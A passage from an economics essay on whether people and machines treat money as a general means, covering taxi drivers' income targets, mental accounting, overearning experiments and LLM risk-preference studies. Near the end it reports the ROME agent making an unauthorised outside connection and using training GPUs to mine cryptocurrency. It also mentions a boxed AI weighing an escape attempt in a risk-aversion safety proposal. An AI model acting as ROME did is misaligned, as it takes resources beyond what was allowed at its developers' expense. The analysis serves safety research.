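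Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, concluded that drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They suggested that a driver sets himself a rough income target for the day and stops when he reaches it. He therefore earns less than he could for the same total hours. With a target of $240, he works 12 hours on a day when he earns $20 an hour and 8 hours on a day when he earns $30, which makes $480 for 20 hours. If he swapped the hours, he would earn $520.

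The evidence came from handwritten trip sheets. The two larger samples covered 1,044 and 712 shifts, and their estimated elasticities were between about −1.3 and −0.9, so drivers worked roughly 9% to 13% less when hourly earnings were 10% higher. If drivers always stopped at a fixed daily income, the elasticity would be −1.

Henry Farber disputed this in a series of studies. In *Is tomorrow another day?* he found that drivers' decisions to stop work depended mainly on how many hours they had worked and only slightly on how much they had earned. But Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalysed the same data and found that it fitted drivers who have targets for both hours and income.

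Electronic records later replaced the handwritten trip sheets. Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, obtained records of every trip in the city from 2009 to 2013 and analysed about five million shifts by a random sample of 8,802 drivers. In all this work, researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a day's income by its hours, so an error in the hours also distorts the hourly earnings. Suppose a driver earns $240 in 8 hours but the record shows 10. His shift looks longer than it was, and his hourly earnings appear to be $24 instead of $30. Such errors make long shifts appear badly paid even if no driver has a target.

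Camerer and his co-authors knew about the problem and corrected for it using other drivers' earnings on the same day, but they sometimes had few other drivers to use, while Farber had thousands. Comparing each driver only with himself, Farber got an elasticity of −0.1 without the correction. With it he got 0.59, so drivers worked about 6% longer when earnings were 10% higher. The elasticity was higher on night shifts (0.63) than on day shifts (0.37), which makes sense because day drivers have to hand the cab over in the afternoon, while night drivers can keep working if the evening is going well.

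Some drivers might still have had targets, so he also estimated a separate elasticity for each of some 2,500 regular drivers. About a quarter of the day drivers and a ninth of the night drivers had negative elasticities, but hardly any were near −1. Drivers responded more to good days as they gained experience, with an elasticity of about 0.3 in their second week and 0.7 by their third year. Those who quit within twelve shifts had responded least. If ignoring a good day is a mistake, drivers seem to either learn not to make it or leave the job.

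Farber also tested economists' explanation for why it is hard to find a taxi in the rain, which was that drivers earn more, reach their daily targets early and go home. He matched the trips with hourly rainfall in Central Park and found that drivers earned no more per hour in the rain. They had passengers for about 5% more of the time, but traffic was slower, so they covered fewer paid miles. There were still 7% fewer taxis on the street. He thinks drivers stop early because they dislike driving in the rain, not because they have earned enough.

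### Is a daily target a mistake?

In the model that Farber tests, a driver still values extra money after reaching his income target, but he values it less. A dollar is worth 1 + α to him below the target and 1 − α above it, so if α is one third, a dollar below the target matters twice as much as a dollar above it. He stops exactly at the target only if the day's wage falls within a certain range. If the wage is higher, he works past the target, and if it is lower, he stops before reaching it. With α at one third and a labor supply elasticity that would be 0.5 without a target, the highest wage in this range is about 26% above the lowest.

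This driver's daily target seems more like a rule of thumb that serves his ends badly than an end in itself. We could say that he has an unusual end and pursues it well, since he maximises a utility function that includes the target, and an economist who is neutral between ends has no grounds to object. But I doubt many drivers would describe themselves that way if someone showed them the $40 they lost by keeping to the target, and the way drivers change with experience also suggests that the target is a rule of thumb.

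In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found a pattern that partly reconciles the two sides. New York drivers were more likely to stop after earning more than usual, but money from the last hour or so had a strong effect and money from early in the shift had little. In their model, a driver's target adapts. After a good morning he expects to earn more that day, so by evening the morning's money no longer makes him feel ahead. A dollar buys the same things whenever he earns it, so giving more weight to recent earnings looks like a failure to maximise, if money and leisure are all he cares about. But this affects when he goes home and doesn't suggest that he has no use for more money.

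### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon had proposed a general theory of such rules in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He argued that people lack the information and computing ability to find the best option, so they set an aspiration level, look at options one at a time, and take the first that meets it. They raise the level if good options turn up easily and lower it if none turn up. He soon called this satisficing.

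Simon's theory is easy to confuse with sensible searching, because both have people stop at a threshold. Suppose a woman is selling her house, each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and waiting for another costs her £2,000. She does best to accept the first offer of at least £280,000, because once she has more than that, waiting for another would gain her less than £2,000 on average. Her threshold depends on the cost of waiting, so if waiting cost only £500, she would hold out for £290,000. A satisficer who had settled on a threshold of £260,000 would accept the first offer of at least that much in both cases.

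To tell them apart, we have to change the cost of continuing and see whether the stopping point moves. Satisficing counts against step 6 if the stopping point stays the same even though the agent would gain by moving it. It doesn't count against step 3, since the satisficer would still welcome a higher price if the first buyer offered one.

### Lottery winners

A higher wage has both an income effect and a substitution effect, but a lottery prize comes close to isolating the income effect because it makes people richer without changing their hourly wage.

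David Cesarini and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, studied Swedish lottery players, whose prizes were assigned at random. Winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor earned roughly 11,000 kronor a year less. The drop was immediate and lasting. Using a model fitted to these results, the researchers estimated that a windfall would reduce a 20-year-old's lifetime earnings by about 17% of its value, and a 60-year-old's by about 4%.

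In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (2024), Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found larger effects in the United States. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, winning households earned about 50 cents less, paid about 10 cents less tax on their earnings, and spent about 60 cents more.

Those figures point more to a preference for leisure than to satiation. Suppose a household disliked work and wanted only $50,000 a year. If it were given $10,000 a year, it would earn $10,000 less and spend no more than before. The American winners gave up about half that much in earnings and spent most of the rest. These are averages, though, so a few households may have been sated even if most were not.

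### The fifteen-hour week

Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that within a century people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off and might work fifteen hours a week. He thought some needs, such as the wish to feel superior to others, might be insatiable, but people would soon satisfy the rest and would then rather spend their energies on other things.

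Timo Boppart and Per Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours worked have fallen by a little under half a per cent a year across countries and over the long run. The United States since the Second World War is an exception, with no clear trend. At 0.45% a year, a 48-hour week in 1930 would shrink to about 31 hours by 2030. Reaching a 15-hour week by then would have required a fall of nearly 1.2% a year.

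Boppart and Krusell show that a stable utility function can produce this slow decline in hours if the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect. For example, if wages grow by 2% a year and hours fall by 0.4%, income still grows by about 1.6%, so people take about a fifth of the gain as time and the rest as goods. On this account, Keynes was wrong to expect that people would run out of things to want.

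One reason they don't, Robertson argued in a later work quoted in *A question of incentive?*, is that leisure becomes boring without money to spend in it, and people's wants adjust to their income, more easily upwards than downwards. Work may also have improved. In *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work*, Epstein and Kimball (2021) show that hours can stay roughly constant if jobs become more pleasant, even when the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. An observer who saw people working long hours might then overestimate how much they wanted the money.

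How much people work also depends on what they can buy. *The Transformation of Labor Supply in the Pre-Industrial World* reports that before industrialisation people began to cut their hours while their incomes were still very low, and that in England this changed before the industrial revolution. It uses a model in which consumption takes time as well as money. More expensive necessities and cheaper goods that take time to enjoy could both have made people work more, but only the cheaper goods would also have made them respond more to wages. A labourer who stopped work early may have had limited wants, or he may have found little to buy that was worth another day's work.

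### How much money would be enough?

This evidence is all indirect, but Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno (2022) asked people directly whether they could have enough, in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*. They asked nearly 8,000 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose among lotteries according to how much money they would want in it. The prizes rose in steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the chance of winning was the same for each. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. In every country, a minority chose the largest prize.

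This is the most direct evidence of satiation, and it counts against the textbook claim that human wants are unlimited. Its implications for behaviour are less clear. Ten million dollars is 250 years' pay at $40,000 a year, so a person who would be satisfied with that amount could spend a whole working life below it, always wanting more.

The choice is also slightly odd, because someone who has no use for more than $10 million should be indifferent between that and $100 billion, since he could leave the rest in the bank. If he prefers the smaller prize, he must see some drawback to holding the larger one. He might expect it to attract begging letters and kidnappers, or think it wrong for anyone to have so much. People also lose nothing by giving a modest answer to a hypothetical question. If wants adjust to income, as Robertson thought, someone who already had the $10 million might answer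 differently.

People sometimes also cite research on happiness as evidence of satiation. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day emotional well-being stopped rising at an income of around $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), the two sides jointly concluded that the levelling off, at about $100,000, applied only to the least happy fifth or so of people, and that happiness kept rising with income for the rest.

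Even a complete plateau in mood wouldn't have shown that people want no more money. A father may want money to pay for his daughter's training, although it won't improve his everyday mood.

### Hunter-gatherers who wanted little

In *The Original Affluent Society*, the opening essay of *Stone Age Economics* (1972), Sahlins argued that people can satisfy their wants either by producing much or by desiring little, and that hunter-gatherer societies had enough because they desired little. He relied on studies of working time, which found that Aboriginal Australians in Arnhem Land spent four or five hours a day getting and preparing food, and that the !Kung of the Kalahari spent about fifteen hours a week getting theirs. Both groups spent much of their remaining time resting, talking and sleeping, although they could apparently have collected more food.

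David Kaplan's *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000) objected that the figures were too weak to support this. The Arnhem Land researchers had watched two small groups for two weeks or less. The fifteen hours for the !Kung left out cooking, toolmaking and other chores, and when the anthropologist Richard Lee later included these, the total was more than forty hours a week. Kaplan also pointed to hunger and high infant mortality, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that people had all they wanted.

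Even if the short hours were accurate, they would not show that wants were limited. In a hot, dry place, rest may be worth more than extra food that will spoil. Sahlins himself stressed that people who move camp have to carry what they own, so a second cooking pot is a burden as well as a convenience. Someone who leaves it behind may have no use for it, or may find it useful but not worth carrying. We could learn more from what the same people acquire once they settle in one place.

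## When people do not treat money as a general means

A nurse who turns down a Saturday shift can still regard money purely as a means. She would then value a pound for what she can do with it, wherever it came from, and place no value on a pound she could never use. Many people don't treat money this way. They divide it by source and purpose, so they don't readily spend money set aside for food on shoes. They also sometimes work to earn more than they can use.

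### Mental accounts

Economists call money fungible because any pound can replace any other. The budget set relies on this, since what an agent can afford depends only on its total wealth. The economist Richard Thaler, who reviewed the evidence in *Mental Accounting Matters* (1999), proposed that people instead keep *mental accounts*. They sort income and spending into categories such as food, holidays and savings, set a rough budget for some of them, and judge a purchase by how much is left in its category. They are reluctant to move money between categories, even when they would gain by it.

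In a well-known example published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they had lost their $10 ticket. Only 46% said they would buy another. Other people imagined that they had not yet bought a ticket and had lost a $10 note on the way, and 88% of them said they would still buy one. Either way, the person is $10 poorer and can see the play for another $10. But people seem to count the lost ticket as part of the price of the play, which then appears to cost $20, and they don't count the lost note that way.

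### Petrol money

Nobody in that survey lost real money, but Hastings and Shapiro (2013), in *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, looked for mental accounts in actual petrol purchases. Their data covered about 10.5 million purchases that 61,494 households made at an American grocery chain's filling stations between 2006 and early 2009. American petrol usually comes in three grades, and many people who buy the more expensive ones drive cars that don't need them.

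Suppose regular petrol costs $2 a gallon, premium costs $2.20, and a household needs 1,200 gallons a year. If both prices rise by $1, premium still costs 20 cents more than regular, and the household has $1,200 less for everything else. A $1,200 drop in income at the old prices would leave it with the same options. If money is fungible, the household should choose the same grade in both cases.

Households did not behave this way. Judging by the difference between richer and poorer households, losing $1,000 in income makes people less than a tenth of a percentage point more likely to buy regular petrol. A $1 rise in the price of petrol costs a typical household about $1,200, but it made people 1.4 percentage points more likely to buy regular. In the main estimates, the marginal value of money rose 15 times more after a rise in petrol prices than after an equal loss of other income. Chicago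 Booth Review, a magazine from the University of Chicago's business school, quotes the researchers' calculation that if money were fungible, the 2008 price spike would have had to cut household incomes by almost $100,000 to have the effect it did.

Later that year the financial crisis deepened and petrol prices fell. Households were cutting back on almost everything, yet they switched to higher grades of petrol. Hastings and Shapiro also checked the same customers' purchases of milk and orange juice. Poorer households bought cheaper brands, but people did not switch to those brands when petrol prices rose. Higher petrol prices seem to have made them economise only on petrol. In the best-fitting model, households try to keep their petrol spending near its usual level.

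These mistakes cost little. A driver who stops buying premium petrol that his car never needed may even be better off. The same researchers later studied a case with much more money at stake.

### Food money

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, gives poor American households a monthly benefit that they can spend only on groceries. For most of them this restriction should make no difference. A family might have $1,500 a month and spend $500 of it on food. If it receives $200 in benefits, it can buy the same food with the benefits and $300 in cash, which leaves $200 more for rent or clothes. The benefit is as good as cash unless the family wants to spend less than $200 on food. About 84% of recipient households spend at least as much on food at home as they get in benefits.

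If such a family would spend 10 cents of an extra dollar of cash on food, the benefit should raise its food spending by about $20 a month. Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, found that households shopping at a large grocery chain spent about $110 a month more on eligible food after they joined the programme, more than half of the benefit.

People who join SNAP have often just lost a job or had a child, which could also change what they eat. So the researchers also used two other changes in benefits. Many households leave the programme after a multiple of six months, when they have to prove again that they qualify, and Congress raised benefits in 2008 and 2009. By all three methods, households spent 50 to 60 cents of each extra dollar of benefits on food. The result also held for households that had previously spent more on food than they received in benefits.

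Hastings and Shapiro measured the effect of cash on food spending using swings in the price of petrol, which left drivers with more or less money for other things. Food spending hardly changed, and they could rule out an effect of more than 10 cents per dollar. The measure is awkward because their earlier work suggests that people budget petrol money separately, and they acknowledge that petrol money may have a special psychological status. But other research on low-income households, using other methods, also puts the effect of cash between 3 and 17 cents per dollar.

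The data came from a single retailer, so part of the increase could have been shopping that households moved from other stores. For this to explain the whole difference between how households spent benefits and cash, the chain's share of a household's food spending would have had to rise by about 15 percentage points when the household joined SNAP. In survey data, the change was about 1 point.

Earlier studies had disagreed. Hilary Hoynes and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach examined the original introduction of food stamps and estimated that households spent 16 to 32 cents of each dollar of benefits on food. Their estimates were much less precise, and they could not rule out that cash had the same effect. A later study of emergency benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic, summarised in Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, again found an effect of roughly 50 cents per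 dollar.

In interviews at a food pantry, people often told researchers that they would spend extra benefits and extra cash differently. Households on SNAP also used fewer coupons and bought fewer store brands, but only for foods that the benefit covered. This is hard to justify financially, because a family that pays for part of its food in cash saves a dollar of cash with every one-dollar coupon and can spend that dollar on anything.

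### Tins, pitchers and stolen quarters

Sociologists describe similar behaviour but explain it differently. In *The Social Meaning of Money* (1994), which covers the United States between 1870 and 1930, Viviana Zelizer argues that people constantly turn one official currency into many kinds of money. She cites research on working-class housewives who kept money for the mortgage, utilities and entertainment in separate tins or labelled envelopes. The wives of unemployed workers in the 1930s used china pitchers. Rent from a spare room might go towards the mortgage, while a child's earnings paid for school clothes. In *Economics and the Social Meaning of Money* (2017), Morduch points to a project that recorded how often low- and moderate-income households in ten parts of the United States still set money aside in this way.

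In some of Zelizer's cases, people treat money differently depending on where it came from. A study of prostitutes in Oslo in the 1980s found that many of them carefully budgeted their welfare payments for rent and bills but quickly spent their earnings from prostitution on going out, drugs and clothes. Marty, a young gang member in 1950s Philadelphia, gave his church the 25 cents his mother had given him but nothing from the gang's robberies. He told his social worker that he could not offer the stolen money to God because it was "not honest money". Simmel had dismissed the idea of blood-stained money as sentimental and expected it to disappear as the money economy spread.

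People also distinguish money by the relationship between giver and recipient. A tip for a waiter and a cheque for a nephew's wedding are both gifts of money, but the nephew might be offended if his uncle called the cheque a tip. According to an UnHerd article that draws on Zelizer's work, married couples had to settle whether the money a husband gave his wife was a payment, an entitlement or a gift. A husband could presumably stop giving the money if it was a gift.

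Marty's behaviour need not be a mistake. If he wants to give God honest money, a stolen quarter can't serve that end, although it would buy the same sweets as his mother's quarter. We can describe him as a rational agent with an end that depends on a coin's history as well as its purchasing power. His case then counts against step 4, the claim that some means serve nearly every end. The shoppers who stopped using coupons are harder to describe as rational, unless they attach some meaning to food money that makes them willing to waste it.

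The Tiv had separate kinds of wealth partly because other people would not exchange one kind for another, but a housewife who sorts her money into tins can use the entertainment money to pay a doctor, and probably will if someone is ill. Zelizer came to think that such distinctions go beyond the household. In La Vie des idées' *Twenty Years After The Social Meaning of Money*, she writes that she would now add a chapter on what the mainstream might call "real money", and that she regrets once using the subtitle "Special Monies".

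### When earmarking helps

Earmarking can also be a sensible precaution against one's own overspending. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a person as a far-sighted planner who has to deal with a series of short-sighted doers. The planner can't supervise every purchase but can make rules, and "don't touch the rent money" is an easy rule to check.

Suppose a couple overspends one month in five and pays a £50 late fee on the rent, an average of £10 a month. If they keep the rent money in a tin and spend it on nothing else, they avoid the fee but sometimes have to borrow for other expenses, which costs them £3 a month in interest. The tin saves them £7 a month overall, although an economist who saw them borrowing at interest with cash in the kitchen might think them foolish.

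Traflet, writing about the history of women's money in the United States, describes "mad money", which a single woman kept for the journey home in case a date went badly. It was useful only if she hadn't already spent it on something else, such as dinner. A strict rule against spending it on other things protected it better than deciding again each time she was tempted.

This defence works for people who expect to be tempted. Someone who always followed her own plans would lose nothing by keeping all her money in one tin. The couple's rule is therefore reasonable only because they fall short of the rational agent that step 6 relies on. The defence also can't easily explain why people switched to more expensive petrol in a recession, since fear of overspending would not obviously lead them to do that.

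### More chocolate than anyone could eat

People who earmark money still have uses for it. It is harder to find out whether people also earn money they have no use for, because almost any amount could be useful to someone. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Retirement Game* points out that people who keep working when they could afford to stop may love their work, want to leave something to their children, or fear misfortune.

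Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Overearning*, designed experiments to remove these reasons. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013), each participant sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a short noise like sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners got one for every 120. They could eat their chocolates afterwards, but knew from the start that they could not take any away.

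The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. According to HuffPost, they had predicted eating only 3.75, so overestimating their appetites does not explain the surplus. The low earners earned 2.5. The researchers concluded that people work until they feel tired, not until they have enough, and called this "mindless accumulation".

On these averages, the high earners pressed the button about 214 times, though they needed only 75 presses to earn the 3.75 chocolates they expected to eat. The low earners pressed it about 300 times, so the pay made some difference, but much less than it should have. Six extra chocolates is a lot, though a few might have been a reasonable precaution against unexpected hunger.

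In another experiment, participants earned jokes, which a computer then showed them within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many did not have enough time to read them. The best number was about 6.6. Participants earned 11.3 without a prompt, but only 6.9 when the researchers first asked how many they wanted. This is good evidence that the extra work was an error, since people who thought about what they wanted did less of it and were happier at the end.

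Hsee says of the experiments, "We're not claiming our result directly applies to real life". The participants had little else to do, and the noise was only mildly unpleasant. The design also removed the good reasons for earning more, so the results cannot show how much of the overtime in an actual office comes from those reasons and how much from habit.

### Working for points

Ten years earlier, Hsee and three colleagues had described a related error in *Medium Maximization* (2003). They offered students a choice between a six-minute task that earned a tub of vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned a tub of pistachio. Most chose the shorter task. For other students, the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one 100. They could exchange 60 points for the vanilla or 100 for the pistachio, and the points had no other use. Far more of these students chose the longer task,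 although most people preferred vanilla.

The students assumed 100 points were better than 60 and didn't look closely enough at what the points would buy. People can make the same mistake with money. A man who compares two jobs by salary alone may choose the one that pays £5,000 more a year and then spend £6,000 more on rent. Unlike the points, though, money can buy almost anything, so a higher salary is usually a good sign that he can do better, and comparing salaries is a decent rule of thumb.

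### Why the very rich keep saving

Economists usually explain saving by what people will later spend. Workers save so that they can live on the money when they retire, and they keep some back in case they fall ill or live longer than expected. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (1998), Christopher Carroll argued that this can't explain how much the richest households save, even if we include what their heirs will spend. A man with $1 billion who spent $10 million a year would take a century to spend it all, even if he earned no interest. Insurance against illness requires far less, and a wish to provide for children can't explain the saving of rich people who have none.

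Carroll concluded that the simplest explanation for how much rich people save is that they want wealth for its own sake, or that unspent wealth gives them something else, such as power or status. Either motive would have the same practical effect on their saving. His model includes wealth directly in the utility function and assumes that the marginal value of spending falls faster than the marginal value of wealth.

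Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Someone divides a fortune between *C*, which he spends, and *W*, which he keeps, both in millions, and his utility is

−1/*C* + ln(1 + *W*).

On Carroll's account, a person might spend all his money if he has 1 million or less. With 5 million he would spend 2 million and keep the rest, and with 109 million he would spend only 10 million. His preferences are the same at every level of wealth, but if he only ever had a modest income, he would never find out that he cared about wealth itself. Robbins considered the miser an oddity, but on Carroll's account many people might behave a little like one if they were rich enough.

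Which of Carroll's two explanations is right matters for the instrumental argument. If a rich woman keeps her shares so that she can control a company and build better trains, her wealth is still a means, which she is using without spending it. If she keeps them simply because she likes being worth a billion, her wealth is an end.

### Income and rank

Status is easier to identify as a separate end, because it depends on what other people have. *Is More Always Better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998) reports a survey in which 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health chose between two worlds. In one they would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. Prices were the same in both, and about half chose the world where they earned $50,000.

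People who chose $50,000 over $100,000 gave up half their purchasing power to be ahead of others. An agent that wanted income only for what it buys would choose $100,000, whatever other people had. When the question was about holidays, far fewer people accepted less in total to have more than others, so they were not competitive about everything.

The answers are hypothetical, and some respondents may not have believed that prices would stay the same. In a real city where everyone else earned twice as much, a person on $100,000 might be outbid for a house near a good school, so rank would partly be a means of getting such things. But if we take the answers at face value, half of these people would give up some income to earn more than others.

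Bostrom also thought that much human accumulation had social motives. But according to the instrumental argument, people will seek money because it helps them achieve their other ends. The argument correctly predicts that Carroll's savers and Solnick and Hemenway's respondents will try to earn something, but anyone who counted them as evidence for it would often be wrong about why they do so. Nearly everyone pursues money, but we can't infer from this how many people pursue it only as a means, or how much they would acquire if they did.

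A person's reason for accumulating money also affects what would make him stop. Someone who saves for fear of illness needs less once he has good insurance. Someone who accumulates by mistake may stop when asked how much he wants, as the people earning jokes did. Someone who wants to be richer than his neighbours needs more whenever they get a rise, and he could also get what he wants by making them poorer.

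## Whether machines fit the economic picture better than people do

People don't always behave as economics assumes. They stop work early, sort their money into tins and earn chocolates they can't eat. In 2008, readers of Omohundro's paper argued in an online comment thread about whether machines would fit the assumptions any better. One complained that the drives he attributed to machines were human drives, which he had unknowingly introduced by relying on the assumptions of microeconomics. This reader pointed out that even Omohundro admitted those assumptions don't fit people, so they might not fit machines either. Another replied that machines would fit them better than people do, because a machine that departed from them would use up its resources without achieving its goals.

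The complaint is stronger now than it was in 2008, when readers could imagine a machine designed from scratch with no human habits. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who hoard, gamble, give money away and decide that they have enough. A model may pick up any of these habits. The waste argument also gives no reason to expect a machine to drop a habit if it is indifferent to the resources the habit wastes.

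There is also a good case for the reply. A taxi driver who goes home early on a good day may never notice the $40 he lost, but a developer can give a model thousands of such choices, find the ones it gets wrong and train it again. Computer scientists have also deliberately tried to build the agent that economic theory describes. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, quotes David Parkes and Michael Wellman, who wrote in 2015 that researchers were trying to construct "a synthetic homo economicus". He also quotes Wagner, who thought that this new species, *machina economicus*, would be "more economic than man". But Wagner thought its computing power would still be finite, so it couldn't always find the best option, which is much the same as what Simon had said about people.

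The reply was about how well machines would pursue their goals, but the complaint was also about what those goals would be. A machine could choose with perfect consistency and have no goal except to lie in the sun. Tests of consistency are therefore relevant to step 6 of the argument, which relies on a rational agent, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a machine has any use for more resources.

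### A hundred points and two accounts

Economists can test whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing what the person wants. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a standard test in which the subject divides 100 points between two accounts. The accounts convert points into money at different rates, and the rates change over 25 rounds. In the version about risk, only one account pays out, and both are equally likely to be chosen.

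Suppose that a point is worth $2 in account A and $1 in account B, and that the rates swap in the next round. A subject who first puts 20 points in A and 80 in B gets $40 in A and $80 in B. If he then puts 80 points in A and 20 in B, he gets $80 in A and $40 in B. In each round, he could have had the other round's result using only 80 of his 100 points. The test assumes non-satiation, meaning that more money is always better. Under that assumption, his choices imply that he prefers each result to the other, so no utility function fits both.

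In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked GPT to make budget decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its choices were more consistent than those of human subjects in a parallel experiment. But GPT's choices also depended on the wording of the problem, which shouldn't matter to a rational agent.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar mixture in twelve later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. They asked each model to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first. When one portfolio had a higher expected return and lower risk, every model chose it. Circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's driver, were rare. Eleven models scored at least 0.957 on an index where 1 means no circular preferences, and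 Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. When two portfolios were identical, most models favoured one position on the list, which does no harm because the money ends up in the same place. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the others also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two, though this could change their choice only when they were nearly indifferent.

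The preference for higher returns is the closest of these results to non-satiation, but it is weak evidence that a model wants money. The question was about a financial portfolio, and anyone who has read about investing knows which answer to give. All twelve models were also averse to risk, though the degree varied nearly fourfold. Buchanan and Foster then trained one open model to several preset levels of risk aversion, and it matched them closely. So consistency doesn't determine how much risk a model will take, and developers can at least partly choose it.

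### Doing the sum

Models that reason before they answer come closer to the economic ideal. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that such models tend to choose rationally regardless of the order of the options or whether the question describes gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Comparisons between related models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference.

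Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found a similar change across generations. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens of an imaginary currency and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They varied the sure amount to find the point at which each model stopped choosing the gamble. The amounts were whole numbers, so a model that gambles against a sure 9 but accepts a sure 10 has a switching point of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral. For OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6.

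Rewording the question hardly moved the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, and its switching point moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 "more stable", but its figures measure spread, so they mean the opposite.)

Omohundro expected machines to become rational because mistakes waste resources. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest instead that newer models seem rational because they calculate each option's expected value and pick the highest. This calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. Older models were also closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the options together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. If this is right, a model can answer exactly like an expected-value maximiser without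 caring whether it gets any tokens.

But consistency didn't always come from that sum. In some realistic stories, a low outcome would close a bridge or get a bank seized, and models consistently avoided the gamble even when the researchers changed the wording. We could still describe their choices with a utility function that drops sharply where the bridge closes.

The leading models became more cautious with larger sums of money, as people tend to do. When a gamble had an expected value of $10, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral, while Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a guaranteed payment about 10% below that value. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would accept about 8% less and Sonnet about 24% less, or roughly $7.6 million.

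In another respect, some models fit economists' assumptions about resources better than people do. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at the same point whether the tokens were for itself, another AI or a human, and whether or not they bought anything. Its choices seem to have depended only on the numbers, unlike those of the young gang member with his stolen quarter. Kimi K3, however, switched at 9.60 for itself but at 7.76 for a human.

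The researchers also told models that their tokens would determine how many extra processor cores they would get for future tasks. Cores are close to the resource that Omohundro's chess robot wanted. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change. A cautious model may dislike risk, or it may have less use for each extra core than for the one before, and Mikaelson and colleagues say they didn't try to separate the two. The models also didn't have to do anything to get the cores, so their choices don't show whether they would make an effort to get more.

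### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

To find out whether machines acquire resources, we have to look at what they do when they can act. *Let It Flow* (2025) gives one of the clearest reports, from the training of ROME, an agent meant to write and run software. Early one morning, a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining.

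The developers first suspected a badly configured system or an intruder. But the alerts recurred, and they coincided with times when the agent was using tools and running code. They found from the logs that the agent had, on its own initiative, made an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency.

The team reports that the prompts contained no request to mine cryptocurrency and that the tasks didn't require it. ROME was learning to complete programming and similar tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. The mining diverted computing time from training at the developers' expense. The team doesn't report how much cryptocurrency ROME mined.

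The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but the evidence doesn't justify the word "instrumental." A resourceful chess robot might also mine to turn computing power into money, but it would have a use for the money. The team gives no sign that ROME had one, and quotes no reasoning in which it planned to spend the money. Training is a more likely explanation. A model that has read a lot of code has probably read about mining on other people's servers, and it may have tried this during training without lowering its score. This is also a guess, since the team reports no experiment that tests it.

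If the guess is right, ROME acquired a resource that was neither useful to it nor worth acquiring. The incident would still be harmful, because the developers lost their computing time either way, but it would be poor evidence for the argument.

To separate the explanations, researchers could give an agent two versions of a task, with spare processors within its reach in both. The processors would improve its score in only one version. An agent that reasoned instrumentally would take them only in that version. If the agent took them in both, it would be more like the people who earned chocolates they couldn't eat.

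### Ten cents a day

Designers might try to limit how much a machine will risk to acquire resources, whatever makes it seek them. Shulman suggested in 2010 that people would be safer with machines that a small amount of resources could satisfy. Salamon presented their joint work, which she says is mostly Shulman's, in the talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*. She imagines a young AI in a box that estimates its chance of escaping at 80% and has to decide whether to try.

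Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, turns this idea into a detailed proposal. They don't suggest training machines to have no interest in resources. They think that this might be extremely difficult, partly because machines will have to acquire resources in many of their training tasks. They would rather give the machine this utility function:

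u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

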